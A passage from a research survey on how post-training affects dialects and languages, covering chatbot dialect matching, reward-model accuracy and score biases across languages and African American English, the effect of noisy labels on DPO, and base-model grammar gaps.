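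|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 56.7% | 0.9% | 28.8% | 0.2% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 58.8% | 0.9% | 25.1% | 0.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 41.1% | 1.5% | 39.1% | 0.6% |

So the models answer in Standard English mainly by default. Kou and colleagues also changed that default in a small model by adding preference pairs that reward matching the user. The models may still have lost some ability, particularly in Singlish. This can't be ruled out because the figures cover only models after DPO, with no base or SFT figures for comparison.

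AAE speakers apparently have to name their dialect to get a reply in it. When the instruction was only to match the user's style, OLMo 2 7B's convergence ratio for British spelling rose from 0.058 to 0.104, but for AAE it rose from 0.001 to just 0.003. Some people may not want to tell a chatbot that they speak AAE.

Models often failed to answer in an Arabic dialect even when the prompt named it. Robinson and colleagues asked in English for answers in particular dialects, and only GPT-4o scored above 13%, which it did for just half of the dialects. One of the researchers needed 14 turns to get ChatGPT to answer in Egyptian Arabic. But adding five examples of dialect answers to the prompt raised Command R+'s scores for every kind of text tested. Five examples can't teach a model a dialect, so Command R+ must already have had much of the ability. The native speakers also found no drop in fluency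 when answers were more dialectal.

A model can produce a dialect's features and still write the dialect badly. When Fleisig and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to match the style of the user's message, native speakers found more stereotyping and poorer comprehension than in its ordinary replies. GPT-4's imitations were warmer and showed better comprehension than GPT-3.5's, but they were 18% worse on stereotyping.

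Sandoval and colleagues got a much better result. They showed GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral two to five real examples of AAE and had them continue a tweet or a passage from an interview. Black American raters judged the results about as authentic as transcripts of real speech, and did not find them mocking or offensive. The real examples probably helped. The task was also easier than a chatbot's, since the models only had to continue someone's own words, not address that person in their dialect. An imitation that sounds natural in a transcript may still seem like mockery in a reply.

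## How well do reward models judge answers in other languages?

On one test in 2024, most reward models were clearly worse at picking the better answer in other languages than in English, and some barely beat chance in Farsi or Hindi. The best recent models come within two points of their English accuracy on the same test. But few tests cover languages like Swahili and Bengali, where preference tuning has sometimes made answers worse. Even a reward model that ranks answers correctly can give less useful scores in one language than in another.

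### A translated test for reward models

Gureja and colleagues built M-RewardBench from RewardBench, an English test with 2,985 prompts. Each prompt has two answers, and people have checked which is better. The measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of prompts for which a reward model scores the better answer higher, so guessing yields 50%. The team translated the prompts and answers with Google Translate, had people check the output, and removed items with several translation errors and items that only make sense in English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon".

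About 2,870 items remained per language. Half test reasoning, mostly in mathematics and code. Another 736 test safety, where the better answer is often a refusal, and 703 are general chat. The paper counts 23 languages besides English but lists results for 22, probably because it counts simplified and traditional Chinese separately.

Translation can change which of two answers is better, so native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish judged a sample of the items. They agreed with the original English labels 80% to 87% of the time before the team refined the data, and 94% to 98% afterwards. Part of the rise may come from the team's discussions with annotators who had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal.

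The test covers three types of reward model:

- classifiers, the ordinary reward models of RLHF;
- chat models trained with DPO, through their implicit scores;
- general language models prompted to say which of two answers is better.

The paper mentions 25 models, though its full table lists 23. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% from English to the other languages for prompted models, and by more than 8% for both classifiers and DPO models. The largest drop was 6% for a prompted model and over 13% for the other two types. The table shows how much accuracy varied across the other languages for six of the models.

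| Reward model | Type | Average | Best language | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | prompted | 83.5% | French, 85.2% | Farsi, 81.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | prompted | 76.6% | Dutch, 77.8% | Korean, 74.3% |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | classifier | 76.2% | Spanish, 79.8% | Hebrew, 64.0% |
| Tülu 2.5 13B RM | classifier | 66.9% | Portuguese, 75.2% | Hindi, 56.3% |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | DPO | 68.1% | German, 73.6% | Farsi, 57.5% |
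| Zephyr 7B Beta | DPO | 65.7% | Russian, 72.0% | Farsi, 55.9% |

The prompted models include the largest ones, but size alone doesn't seem to explain their advantage. Gemma 2 9B, which is prompted, and URM Llama 3.1 8B are about the same size and about equally accurate on average, but the gap between their best and worst languages is 3.5 points for Gemma and 15.8 for URM. The type of reward model therefore seems to matter, although these two also have different base models.

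Scores fell most on ordinary chat, where URM Llama 3.1 8B and Tülu 2 13B DPO each lost more than 20 points, while GPT-4 Turbo lost 1.6. On reasoning, the ten best models lost an average of only 2.3 points, perhaps because arithmetic and code look much the same in any language.

Translation quality affects these scores. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with NLLB 3.3B, a weaker open translation model, scores were 1 to 3 points lower. Better translations than Google's might raise scores a little, so part of the 3% drop for prompted models may come from the translations rather than from how well the models judge other languages.

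### What a translated test leaves out

A test translated from English can't include problems that arise only in other languages. Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) tried to include such problems in *MM-EVAL*, whose main part has 4,981 items in 18 languages, including Swahili, Basque and Galician. The chat items come from conversations that people had ranked. Other items are about rhymes, alphabetical order or words that sound alike. Some pair a good answer with a copy into which GPT-4o had inserted words from another language. The rest cover mathematics and safety.

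The paper reports an average accuracy of 68.9% for 12 reward models and judges, but the totals in its table average 66.7%. Safety questions lowered the average because most models scored near or below chance on them. In low-resource languages, accuracy was 12.8% lower than in English on linguistic questions and 18.4% lower on safety questions.

In mathematics, by contrast, the models did better in low-resource languages. Another language model, Qwen2.5 72B, wrote the solutions they judged. Son and colleagues think its wrong solutions are persuasive in English but obviously bad in low-resource languages, so they are easier to reject there. If so, a reward model's high accuracy in a language may only mean that the wrong answers in that language are easy to spot.

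The MM-Eval paper also checks whether scores on MM-Eval and M-RewardBench predict how useful a reward model is. A small Qwen model wrote 32 solutions to each competition problem in a multilingual set, and each of five reward models picked the solution it scored highest. Reward models with higher MM-Eval scores picked correct solutions more often ($R^2 = 0.85$), while M-RewardBench scores had almost no relation to how often they did so. This is weak evidence against M-RewardBench because it covers only five models and one kind of task. But Gureja and colleagues, who created M-RewardBench, also say they don't know whether its scores predict the quality of the models that developers later train.

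### How far newer reward models have caught up

The 2024 scores are now out of date. Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *MR3*, report these accuracies for their own reward model, which they trained on data in 72 languages, and for several others:

| Reward model | RewardBench (English) | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus 14B | 79.7% | 79.5% | 77.3% |
| Nemotron-Multilingual 49B | 89.6% | 89.0% | 76.3% |
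| R3 14B | 91.0% | 88.1% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3 14B, prompted | 89.7% | 88.5% | 84.3% |
| mR3 14B | 90.8% | 89.2% | 86.1% |

GPT-4 Turbo led M-RewardBench in 2024 with 83.5%. Qwen3 4B, a small open model, now scores 84.5% without training as a judge. mR3 scores 1.6 points lower in other languages than in English, which means about 17% more errors. Nemotron has a smaller gap, but it scores only 76.3% on MM-Eval. Similar scores across languages on translated questions evidently don't guarantee good judgement on questions written for other languages.

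Classifiers have improved as well. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) reports 88.2% on M-RewardBench for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a classifier trained only on English preferences, compared with 76.2% for the best classifier in 2024. The Skywork model scored above 90% in all six Western European languages, which implies an average of about 87% in the others. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a prompted model, averaged 90.8%, with little difference between those six languages and the rest. RewardBench has been public since 2024, so some newer models may have been trained on its questions, but that would not obviously explain why the gap between languages shrank.

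Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) say that M-RewardBench includes no low-resource languages. Their paper, *Lost in Translation*, adds Bengali and Kazakh in a test of judges that compare answers to questions about images. GPT-5 chose the better answer 81.7% of the time in English and 80.6% in both Bengali and Kazakh. The accuracy of weaker judges varied more across languages. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 58.7% in Greek and 51.9% in Kazakh.

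In an earlier experiment, Lee and colleagues found that preference tuning made Bengali answers worse, but GPT-5 was their only judge. Their finding is more believable if GPT-5 judges Bengali almost as well as English. The GPT-5 result supports their finding only indirectly, because the items in the newer test are translated questions about pictures.

### What wrong labels do to DPO

Developers often use a reward model or a judge model to choose the better answer in each DPO pair. If it chooses less accurately in Farsi than in Portuguese, how much less does the model being trained learn in Farsi?

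At the start of DPO, the trained model and the starting model are identical. The loss then treats every pair alike, and the training step for one pair moves the model's parameters in proportion to

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,g, \qquad g=\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

This makes the winner $y_w$ more likely and the loser $y_l$ less likely. If the labels are the wrong way round, the two answers swap places and the step becomes $-\frac{\beta}{2}g$, which is equally large and in the opposite direction. Suppose a label is right with probability $a$, and let $g$ point towards the answer that is really better. The average step is

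$$a\cdot\frac{\beta}{2}\,g-(1-a)\cdot\frac{\beta}{2}\,g=(2a-1)\,\frac{\beta}{2}\,g$$

Perfect labels give a factor of 1. Random labels ($a = 0.5$) give 0, so the model learns nothing on average.

Tülu 2 13B DPO was right 73.4% of the time in Portuguese and 57.5% in Farsi. If it labelled the training pairs, the factors would be 0.47 and 0.15, so the average step would be about three times as large in Portuguese as in Farsi. The random part of the steps doesn't shrink with the average, so finding the right direction equally reliably would take roughly ten times as many pairs in Farsi (the square of 0.47 / 0.15).

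Longer training doesn't remove the disadvantage. Over many similar pairs, the DPO loss is lowest when the model's implied probability of preferring the better answer equals $a$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better answer then scores $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$ higher, which is 1.0 in Portuguese and 0.3 in Farsi. With perfect labels, this difference could keep growing.

This calculation rests on several assumptions:

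- The labels are as accurate on the training pairs as on the benchmark. Training pairs often come from a single model and may be closer in quality, which would make mistakes more common.
- Mistakes are random. If a reward model always prefers longer Farsi answers, for example, training teaches the model to write longer answers instead of cancelling out.
- The Farsi pairs are the only source of learning in Farsi. In practice, gains carry over from other languages, as they did in Dang and colleagues' experiments.

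Nobody is known to have used Tülu 2 to label Farsi data, and newer reward models would do much less damage. With mR3's accuracies, the factor is 0.82 in English and averages 0.78 in the other languages. If developers use a recent reward model, labelling errors no longer look like a large source of unequal gains for the languages in M-RewardBench.

### When a whole language gets higher scores

Pairwise accuracy does not measure whether answers in one language get higher scores overall. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had four prompted judges and four reward models score the same 400 answers in English and in the 22 languages of M-RewardBench. The answers got higher scores in languages that the models know less well. On a scale from 1 to 5, the prompted judges gave average scores of 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian.

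For the reward models, English had the lowest average score and Greek the highest. Zhou and colleagues compared each language's score with its share of the pages in Common Crawl, a large archive of the web. The Spearman correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a language with fewer pages always scored higher than one with more.

For each reward model and category, they then used the median score as a single cutoff and accepted every answer above it. Acceptance rates in the most and least favoured languages differed by 33 points on average and by 43 points on the harder chat questions. On safety questions, one Skywork reward model accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones, although its pairwise accuracy was high in both languages (93% and 87%). Two other prompted judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, also favoured lower-resource languages, with acceptance gaps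 of 14 to 33 points.

Whether this matters for preference tuning depends on how the scores are used. Suppose the score $r$ is the sum of a judgement of the content, $q$, and an offset $b_\ell$ that is the same for every answer in language $\ell$:

$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+b_\ell$$

An offset, such as the five-point penalty on Bengali answers in the earlier example, cancels out when the scores of two answers in the same language are subtracted. It therefore doesn't change which answer wins, the pairwise accuracy, the labels for DPO or the update in RLOO. Zhang and colleagues rely on this when they use an English-trained reward model to rank answers within each language.

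The offset does matter when developers apply one cutoff to answers in several languages, for instance to choose training examples. If scores in two languages are equally spread out but their averages are one standard deviation apart, a cutoff halfway between the averages passes about 69% of answers in the favoured language and 31% in the other. The problem may be minor for Skywork-Reward-V2, at least for Western European languages. When Zhang and colleagues used it to score a model's answers in seven languages, the averages differed by at most 0.9 points, against a standard deviation of about 6 within each language. Even the largest gap would give pass rates of about 53% and 47%.

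The offset also fails to cancel when two answers to one prompt are in different languages:

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=q(x,y_1)-q(x,y_2)+b_{\ell_1}-b_{\ell_2}$$

If a Hindi answer scores one point higher than an equally good English one, it beats the English answer 73% of the time. Under the RLHF objective, that advantage multiplies the odds of answering in Hindi by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. This would help someone writing in Hindi by countering the drift into English that Li and colleagues saw in reasoning models. It would be a problem for someone writing in English, although the odds start very low if the model almost never answers English prompts in Hindi.

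Zhou and colleagues always used the same language for the prompt and the answer, so the higher scores could come from the language of either. An offset that comes from the prompt would cancel when answers to the same prompt are compared, even if the model switches languages. MM-Eval comes closer to testing a switch because it includes answers that mix in foreign words. The reward models scored the unmixed answer higher 54% to 98% of the time, so some of them hardly penalise a change of language.

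### An offset or a narrower scale?

Reward models may not raise scores in lower-resource languages by the same amount for good and poor answers. Zhou and colleagues scored only the worse answer of each pair, to avoid a cluster of scores near the maximum. Their results show that poor answers get higher scores in lower-resource languages, but not whether good answers do too.

Son and colleagues scored good and bad answers in 122 language varieties. Each good answer was a reading test with a passage and a matching question, and each bad one combined parts of unrelated tests. In lower-resource languages, the bad answers scored higher and the good ones lower, so the two averages were closer together. For example, the judge model Prometheus 2 gave a good test 5 out of 5 in English but 1 in Malayalam, where its feedback described flaws that weren't there. It also gave a jumbled test 1 in English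 but 5 in Amharic.

The two studies agree on poor answers, and a narrower scale would explain those results as well as an offset does. Zhou and colleagues' data also point to some narrowing. After they subtracted each language's average, the scores had a standard deviation of 5.92 in English and 4.69 in Farsi. Subtracting the averages still left a mean difference in acceptance rates of 11.6 points, down from 33.4.

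A narrower scale shrinks the score difference between two answers in the same language, whereas an offset cancels out. Suppose scores in language $\ell$ are $c_\ell\,q(x,y)+b_\ell$, with $c_\ell$ below 1. The difference between two answers is then $c_\ell\,[q(x,y_1)-q(x,y_2)]$. Their order doesn't change, so pairwise accuracy and DPO labels are unaffected, but RLHF depends on the size of the difference. In the invented example from the start, a two-point lead for good answers at $\beta = 1$ raised their share from 5% to 28%. If $c_\ell$ is 0.8, roughly the ratio of the Farsi and English spreads, the share rises only to 21%.

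RLHF could therefore improve lower-resource languages less even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. Methods like GRPO avoid this problem because they rescale scores within each group of answers. No published experiment seems to have measured how much the narrower score ranges contribute to the differences between languages after training.

The translations in M-RewardBench may also affect its results. Gureja and colleagues, who made the dataset, say they used Google Translate and then filtered the output, although Zhou and colleagues describe the texts as professional human translations. The English answers are originals and the others are mostly machine translations, so they may differ in more than language. Machine translation might tidy up a badly written answer or blur its mistakes, and either could raise the answer's score.

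The human checks don't settle this, because they confirmed only which of two answers was better, not that each answer was as good as its original. For translation to explain why Hindi and Hebrew score above French and Italian, it would have to change answers more in some languages than in others. That is possible, since translation systems also have less data for Hindi and Hebrew. Scoring a sample of careful human translations with the same reward models would show how much of the effect remains.

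Zhou and colleagues offer a different explanation, that models give higher scores when they are less certain. Languages whose texts were harder for the models to predict did get higher scores on average. Within a single language, though, harder-to-predict texts often scored lower, especially in chat, so uncertainty may be part of the explanation but can't be all of it.

### English reward models can still help

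Reward models can be useful in every language without being equally accurate in all of them. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human judgements in one language and used them to improve a model's answers in another. They tested summarization in English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and open-ended conversation in English, Spanish and Russian.

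They used the reward models for reinforcement learning and for best-of-n, in which the SFT model generates several answers and the reward model selects one, with no further training. On the conversation dataset they used only best-of-n, because reinforcement learning didn't work well there.

Native or advanced speakers then compared the results with answers from the SFT model. They judged 250 examples per language pair for reinforcement learning and 100 for best-of-n. Answers produced using a reward model from another language won more than 70% of the comparisons in the best case. GPT-4 and a large PaLM 2 model judged many more language pairs and mostly found improvements too. They agreed with the human judges 59% to 69% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

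In some cases, a reward model trained in another language worked better than one trained in the target language, and English was most often the best training language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model can learn to give higher scores to answers containing particular words in its own language, which a model writing in that language can exploit. A model writing in Spanish can't easily exploit a bias towards certain English words. Their direct evidence is thin, because word counts alone explained 65% of the variation in scores when a reward model judged its own language and 63% when it judged another.

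They also machine-translated the preference data and trained a reward model in the target language. Across 30 language pairs, that approach won 57.5% of comparisons against the SFT model, and the reward models trained on untranslated data won 58.8%. The difference is small, but it suggests that translating English preference data is often unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues report that Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found robust transfer from English in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*.

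These results don't conflict with the lower accuracies on M-RewardBench. A reward model that is right 60% of the time still picks the better answer more often than chance, so it can improve a model in every language, but more in English. Wu and colleagues measured win rates within each language, which can't show whether the gap between languages changed.

Their experiment comes close to testing whether reward models cause the gaps, because it changes only the reward model. Replacing an English reward model with one trained in the target language often didn't produce clearly better answers, as it should have if training reward models mainly in English were holding other languages back. A lack of local preference data therefore seems unlikely to be the main cause of a gap for languages like Russian and Turkish. However, the experiment included no language as poorly covered as Swahili, and its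 base models already had some command of every language tested.

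## Do reward models mark down dialect?

Whether reward models mark down African American English (AAE) depends heavily on whether a program or a person produced the text. When researchers use a program to convert a benchmark into AAE, reward models pick the better answer slightly less often and give the converted text clearly lower scores. But when people write the AAE text, most of the models tested don't favour the Standard English version. The evidence is therefore stronger that reward models are less accurate on AAE than that they generally penalise dialect or steer replies towards Standard English.

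### A benchmark converted by rule

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models (12 classifiers and 5 DPO models) with about 2 to 20 billion parameters. They used RewardBench, the English original of M-RewardBench, and removed items containing code because changing a keyword can break a program. This left 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer.

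They converted the prompts and answers in two steps. The first applied ten grammar rules from *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which drew them from linguistic research. One rule deletes "is" and "are", as in "We better than before". Another turns "He doesn't have a camera" into "He don't have no camera". The second step used PhonATe, a program by Deas and colleagues that respells words to reflect pronunciation, so "the" can become "deh".

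The rules are meant to preserve meaning, so Mire and colleagues assumed that the better answer stays better. Their only evidence for this was a limited check of their own.

### Accuracy falls by about four points

All 17 models chose the better answer less often in AAE than in Standard English. Average accuracy fell from 78% to 74%. The losses ranged from 1 to 7 points, and 12 were statistically significant. When a question in Standard English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model rightly scored a refusal above the answer "1234". It scored "1234" higher when the question was reworded in AAE as "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

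If a reward model with these average accuracies labelled the training pairs for DPO, the earlier calculation implies that the average step at the start of training would be 0.56 of its full size in Standard English and 0.48 in AAE, about 14% smaller. That is a real disadvantage for AAE, but a much smaller one than Farsi's in the earlier example.

The conversion rules change some answers more than others, so a penalty on AAE may fall unequally within a pair instead of cancelling out. In one item, the right answer to "Divide 45 by 9" became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5". The reward model gave a higher score to the wrong answer, "22.5", which has no words to convert. In four of the eight errors that Mire and colleagues print, the wrong answer is a number or a short refusal that conversion barely changed, while the right answer has many altered words.

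Across the 17 models, the correlation between how much a model marks down converted text and how much accuracy it loses is about −0.2. RM-Mistral 7B, for example, has the largest gap in scores but lost only 2 points of accuracy. If uneven conversion were the main cause of the accuracy loss, the models with the largest score gaps should also lose the most accuracy. So part of the loss probably reflects real difficulty in judging the text.

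Mire and colleagues suggest that reward models see too little AAE in training. A dialect classifier gave samples of the models' training data an average AAE score of 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.39 for AAE that people wrote. This explanation is plausible but untested, since they trained no reward models. The models they tested are also old. Newer reward models are much more accurate in other languages, and the same may be true of AAE.

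### Lower scores for converted text, but not for tweets

To see whether reward models score AAE lower in general, Mire and colleagues compared the scores of matched texts. They report the result as Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\text{average of } (r_{\text{standard}} - r_{\text{AAE}})}{s}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $s$ is a standard deviation. Dividing by $s$ makes models with different scoring scales comparable. A positive $d$ means the standard version scores higher on average. By a common rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If $s$ is the spread of the differences within pairs and these follow a bell curve, the standard version scores higher in about 67% of pairs when $d$ is 0.44, and in about 85% when $d$ is 1.03.

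Those two values are the smallest and largest that Mire and colleagues found on the converted benchmark, where all 17 models favoured Standard American English. They also tested 2,365 pairs of texts written by people. Most pairs consist of an AAE tweet and its rewrite in Standard American English, and the rest come from other online sources and transcribed speech. On these pairs, 11 of the 17 models favoured AAE, nine of them significantly, and the other six significantly favoured Standard American English. In their abstract, Mire and colleagues write that reward models "frequently disprefer" AAE, but they don't mention this reversal.

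The table shows the results for seven of the models.

| Reward model | Type | Change in accuracy (points) | $d$, converted text | $d$, human-written text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral 7B | classifier | −2 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| InternLM2 20B | classifier | −4 | 0.78 | −0.05 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B RM | classifier | −7 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | classifier | −7 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Tülu 2 7B DPO | DPO | −5 | 0.48 | −0.49 |
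| SOLAR 10.7B | DPO | −5 | 0.47 | −0.65 |
| Qwen1.5 7B Chat | DPO | −6 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

The human-written test has its own weakness, because reward models score answers to prompts and tweets have no prompt. Mire and colleagues left the prompt empty and say they don't know how this affects the scores. The empty prompt may matter most for DPO models, which account for the three strongest leans towards AAE. Kou and colleagues found that some DPO updates make unlikely wording more probable in general, which could raise these models' scores for AAE. The 12 classifiers average 0.02, practically no lean in either direction.

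A second analysis used the dialect classifier to rate how strongly each human-written text resembles AAE, and correlated that rating with the reward. Nine models gave lower rewards to texts with more AAE, and eight gave higher ones. (The paper's main text reverses the meaning of the correlation's sign, but the caption to the results explains it correctly.) This analysis compares texts about different things, so it is weaker evidence than the matched pairs. The two methods give opposite results for Qwen1.5.

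Some of the apparent preference for a dialect may be a preference for text that nobody has rewritten. Most models gave the original the higher score both in the benchmark, where the AAE is derived from the standard text, and in the tweets, where the AAE is the original.

### Dialect or unnatural writing?

The lower benchmark scores could be due to AAE itself or to clumsy conversion. In the converted answers, "person" becomes "pussen" and "euthanize" becomes "ufenize". AAE speakers who rated PhonATe's output gave it 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

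The grammar rules have better support. Ziems and colleagues had three AAE speakers from Atlanta judge each change in 2,556 converted sentences. Depending on the rule, at least two of the three accepted 91% to 98% of the changes, and all three accepted 58% to 85%. Overall agreement among the speakers was only fair.

These figures describe single changes, but a chatbot's answer may contain dozens. If each change independently has a 95% chance of being acceptable, there is only a 36% chance that all the changes in an answer with 20 are acceptable. Some rules also make predictable errors, such as removing the possessive from brand names like Reese's Pieces.

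Even when each change is correct, the converted text can contain too many AAE features to sound natural. Speakers choose how many to use according to the situation, while the program applies a rule wherever it can. Ziems and colleagues warn that the resulting density "may appear exaggerated" and advise developers to test their models on real dialect as well. When they asked speakers to approve converted sentences or write their own versions, the speakers rewrote about 31% of the sentences.

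*DiaLLM* (2026) shows a related problem. It trained models with a reward for documented features of English dialects, which raised the density of those features in all three model families. But in two of the families, a separate analysis found fewer dialect markers than other training methods had produced.

On the other hand, converted grammar doesn't seem to exaggerate how hard AAE is to understand. Ziems and colleagues tested how well RoBERTa classified film reviews as positive or negative. After training on standard text, it scored 94.6% on standard reviews, 93.2% on reviews converted using only grammar rules, and 92.0% on the set that speakers had approved or rewritten. This supports the accuracy result more than it supports the lower scores, because a model can understand a sentence and still rate it as badly written.

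Language models can also write AAE, and other language models generally prefer the result to rule-based text. *AAVENUE* (Gupta, Yurtseven and colleagues, 2024) had five judge models compare the two kinds on nine sets of text, and they preferred GPT-4o mini's versions in 41 of the 45 comparisons. *EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) found preference rates of at least 74% for model-written text across five dialects. So rule-based conversion seems to lower a text's score beyond any penalty for dialect.

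But judge models may favour text from a language model, and neither project asked speakers to compare the two kinds of text. The speakers rated only the model-written versions. In *AAVENUE*, they gave these about 7 out of 10 for accuracy as AAE. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), AAE speakers gave two model-based converters 7.97 and 7.62 out of 10 for realism.

Unfamiliarity alone probably doesn't explain the low scores. Yang measured language models' perplexity on such texts, which is higher when a model gives the actual words lower probabilities. Perplexity per token was about 3.1 times as high for rule-converted AAE as for the standard originals, and 2.9 times as high for human-written AAE tweets as for their standard rewrites. Yet most reward models tended to favour AAE in Mire and colleagues' human-written set, which consists mostly of these same tweets.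 The comparison is imperfect, because Yang's converted text lacks PhonATe's spellings and probably has lower perplexity than Mire and colleagues' converted text. Still, it fits the higher scores that Zhou and colleagues found for lower-resource languages.

A better test would include standard text with a similar number of random errors. If converted AAE scored no lower than equally garbled Standard English, the penalty would be for bad writing. Eida and colleagues used a similar control for Arabic, comparing two Egyptian dialects against ungrammatical sentences, but they tested language models rather than reward models. The more important missing test would use prompts and answers that AAE speakers wrote themselves, which Mire and colleagues also call for.

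### The same answer to a question in two dialects

Yang's reward-model tests come closer to real dialect in a chat-like setting. She took 1,200 pairs of problems from her version of ReDial, in which people had translated Standard English problems into AAE, and attached the same correct answer to both versions. Ten reward models from three developers, some newer than those in the earlier study and ranging from 3 to 70 billion parameters, then scored each problem with its answer. If a model's score depended only on meaning, it would be the same for both versions.

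Five models gave significantly higher scores when the question was in Standard American English, and three when it was in AAE. The other two showed no clear difference. Yang's test statistics imply a $d$ of at most 0.42 in either direction, and below 0.15 for six of the ten models. On average, the models favoured Standard English in programming and AAE in logic and planning, while the small difference in mathematics could be chance. Yang reports that every model's preference changed direction between tasks.

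This kind of bias may have no effect on preference tuning, because a score difference that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the RLHF target. The dialect of the question could affect training only if it changed which of two answers scored higher, or by how much. Yang scored only correct answers, so her test can't show whether it does.

She also had the reward models score single words and word fragments as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Some appeared only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", and others only in the standard ones, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". All ten models gave the dialect words higher scores on average, by about 0.27 standard deviations. The difference was largest for words from the Singaporean and Chicano English texts and almost absent for those from the Indian English texts.

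That is evidence against a blanket penalty on dialect vocabulary, but it is not good evidence that reward models favour dialect, because the words in the two groups have different meanings, and "regardless" is a strange answer to a question about the greatest thing ever.

The two studies conflict less than they first seem to, because they scored different things:

| Test | Source of the AAE | What differs between versions | Direction |
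|---|---|---|---|
| Mire and colleagues, benchmark | rules | the answer and, it seems, the prompt | all 17 favour standard |
| Mire and colleagues, tweets and other texts | people | the whole text, with no prompt | 6 lean standard, 11 lean AAE |
| Yang, problems | people | the question only | 5 favour standard, 3 favour AAE, 2 unclear |
| Yang, single words | dialect texts | the word | all 10 favour dialect words |

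Reward models showed a large and uniform preference for the standard dialect only when the dialect text had been produced by rule-based conversion. Much of that preference may be a response to the conversion. This isn't proven, because the converted benchmark is also the only one of these tests that compares full chatbot answers in two dialects. A reward model could score a tweet or a question the same in either dialect and still penalise dialect in an assistant's reply.

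### Do reward models steer replies towards Standard English?

A reward model would encourage a chatbot to match the user's dialect if it scored an AAE answer to an AAE prompt above the standard version. Mire and colleagues tested this by pairing original and converted prompts with original and converted answers. All 17 models favoured the standard answer, both after AAE prompts (effect sizes of 0.34 to 0.85) and after standard prompts (0.39 to 0.96).

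The dialect of the prompt therefore made little difference, and converted answers still scored lower. On average, the lean towards the standard answer was 0.62 after standard prompts and 0.57 after AAE prompts. It was slightly smaller after AAE prompts in 13 of the 17 models, which may be a faint preference for answers that match the prompt's dialect.

This result is the most uniform in the paper, but every AAE answer in it came from the conversion program, so odd spellings alone could make the standard answer win. The accuracy test is less exposed to this problem because both answers in each pair are converted. Kou and colleagues found that DPO updates favour matching British spelling over matching AAE, which is consistent with the steering result, but a program wrote the AAE replies in that study too.

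Reward models may favour replies closer to the standard, and some dialect speakers may share that preference. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of six varieties, including Indian and Nigerian English, chose between a reply with light dialect and one with as much dialect as a user might write. They preferred the lighter reply in 80.65% of cases and the heavier one in 4.23%. According to the comments, some features sound natural from a user but inappropriate from an assistant. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which AAE speakers trusted an AAE chatbot less than a Standard English one. A reward model trained on these speakers' judgements might also give lower scores to replies in heavy dialect, though not necessarily to those in light dialect.

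### Dialects of other languages

No published study seems to have tested reward models on dialects of languages other than English. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) examines bias in language models, but reward models built from them may not have the same bias.

The nearest evidence comes from Arabic translation. Researchers often grade translations with COMET, which is similar to a reward model because it is trained to predict human ratings of quality. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* found that COMET tends to favour text close to Modern Standard Arabic and can't be made to penalise a translation in the wrong dialect. If a developer used such a score as a reward for translation into Moroccan Arabic, a model could score highly by translating into Modern Standard Arabic instead. General-purpose reward models might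 have the same flaw, but unlike COMET, they normally don't have a reference text to compare each output with.

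## How much of the gap is already in the base model?

For languages with little text on the web, nearly all of the gap can exist before post-training starts. Base models also predict African American English (AAE) less well than Standard American English. But an SFT model and the preference-tuned model made from it share a base model, so a weak base model can't by itself explain why a gap changes from one to the other.

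### Grammar in 101 languages

The broadest evidence on languages comes from *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026), which tested base and post-trained models from six families on MultiBLiMP, a set of 121,305 sentence pairs. The sentences in a pair differ in one word form, as in "The points system acts as a guide" and "The points system act as a guide". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing yields 50%. The test suits base models because it doesn't require them to follow an instruction or answer in a set format.

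The table shows average accuracy for the largest model in each family, with languages grouped by how much text they have in Common Crawl.

| Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | Examples | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| over 100 billion | 7 | English, Russian | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | Dutch, Turkish | 93.9% | 89.9% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | Gujarati, Welsh | 83.2% | 79.0% |
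| 10 million or fewer | 36 | Abkhaz, Gothic | 65.3% | 62.5% |

The top and bottom groups were 32.5 points apart in the base models and 32.0 points apart after post-training, so on this test the whole gap in points was already in the base models.

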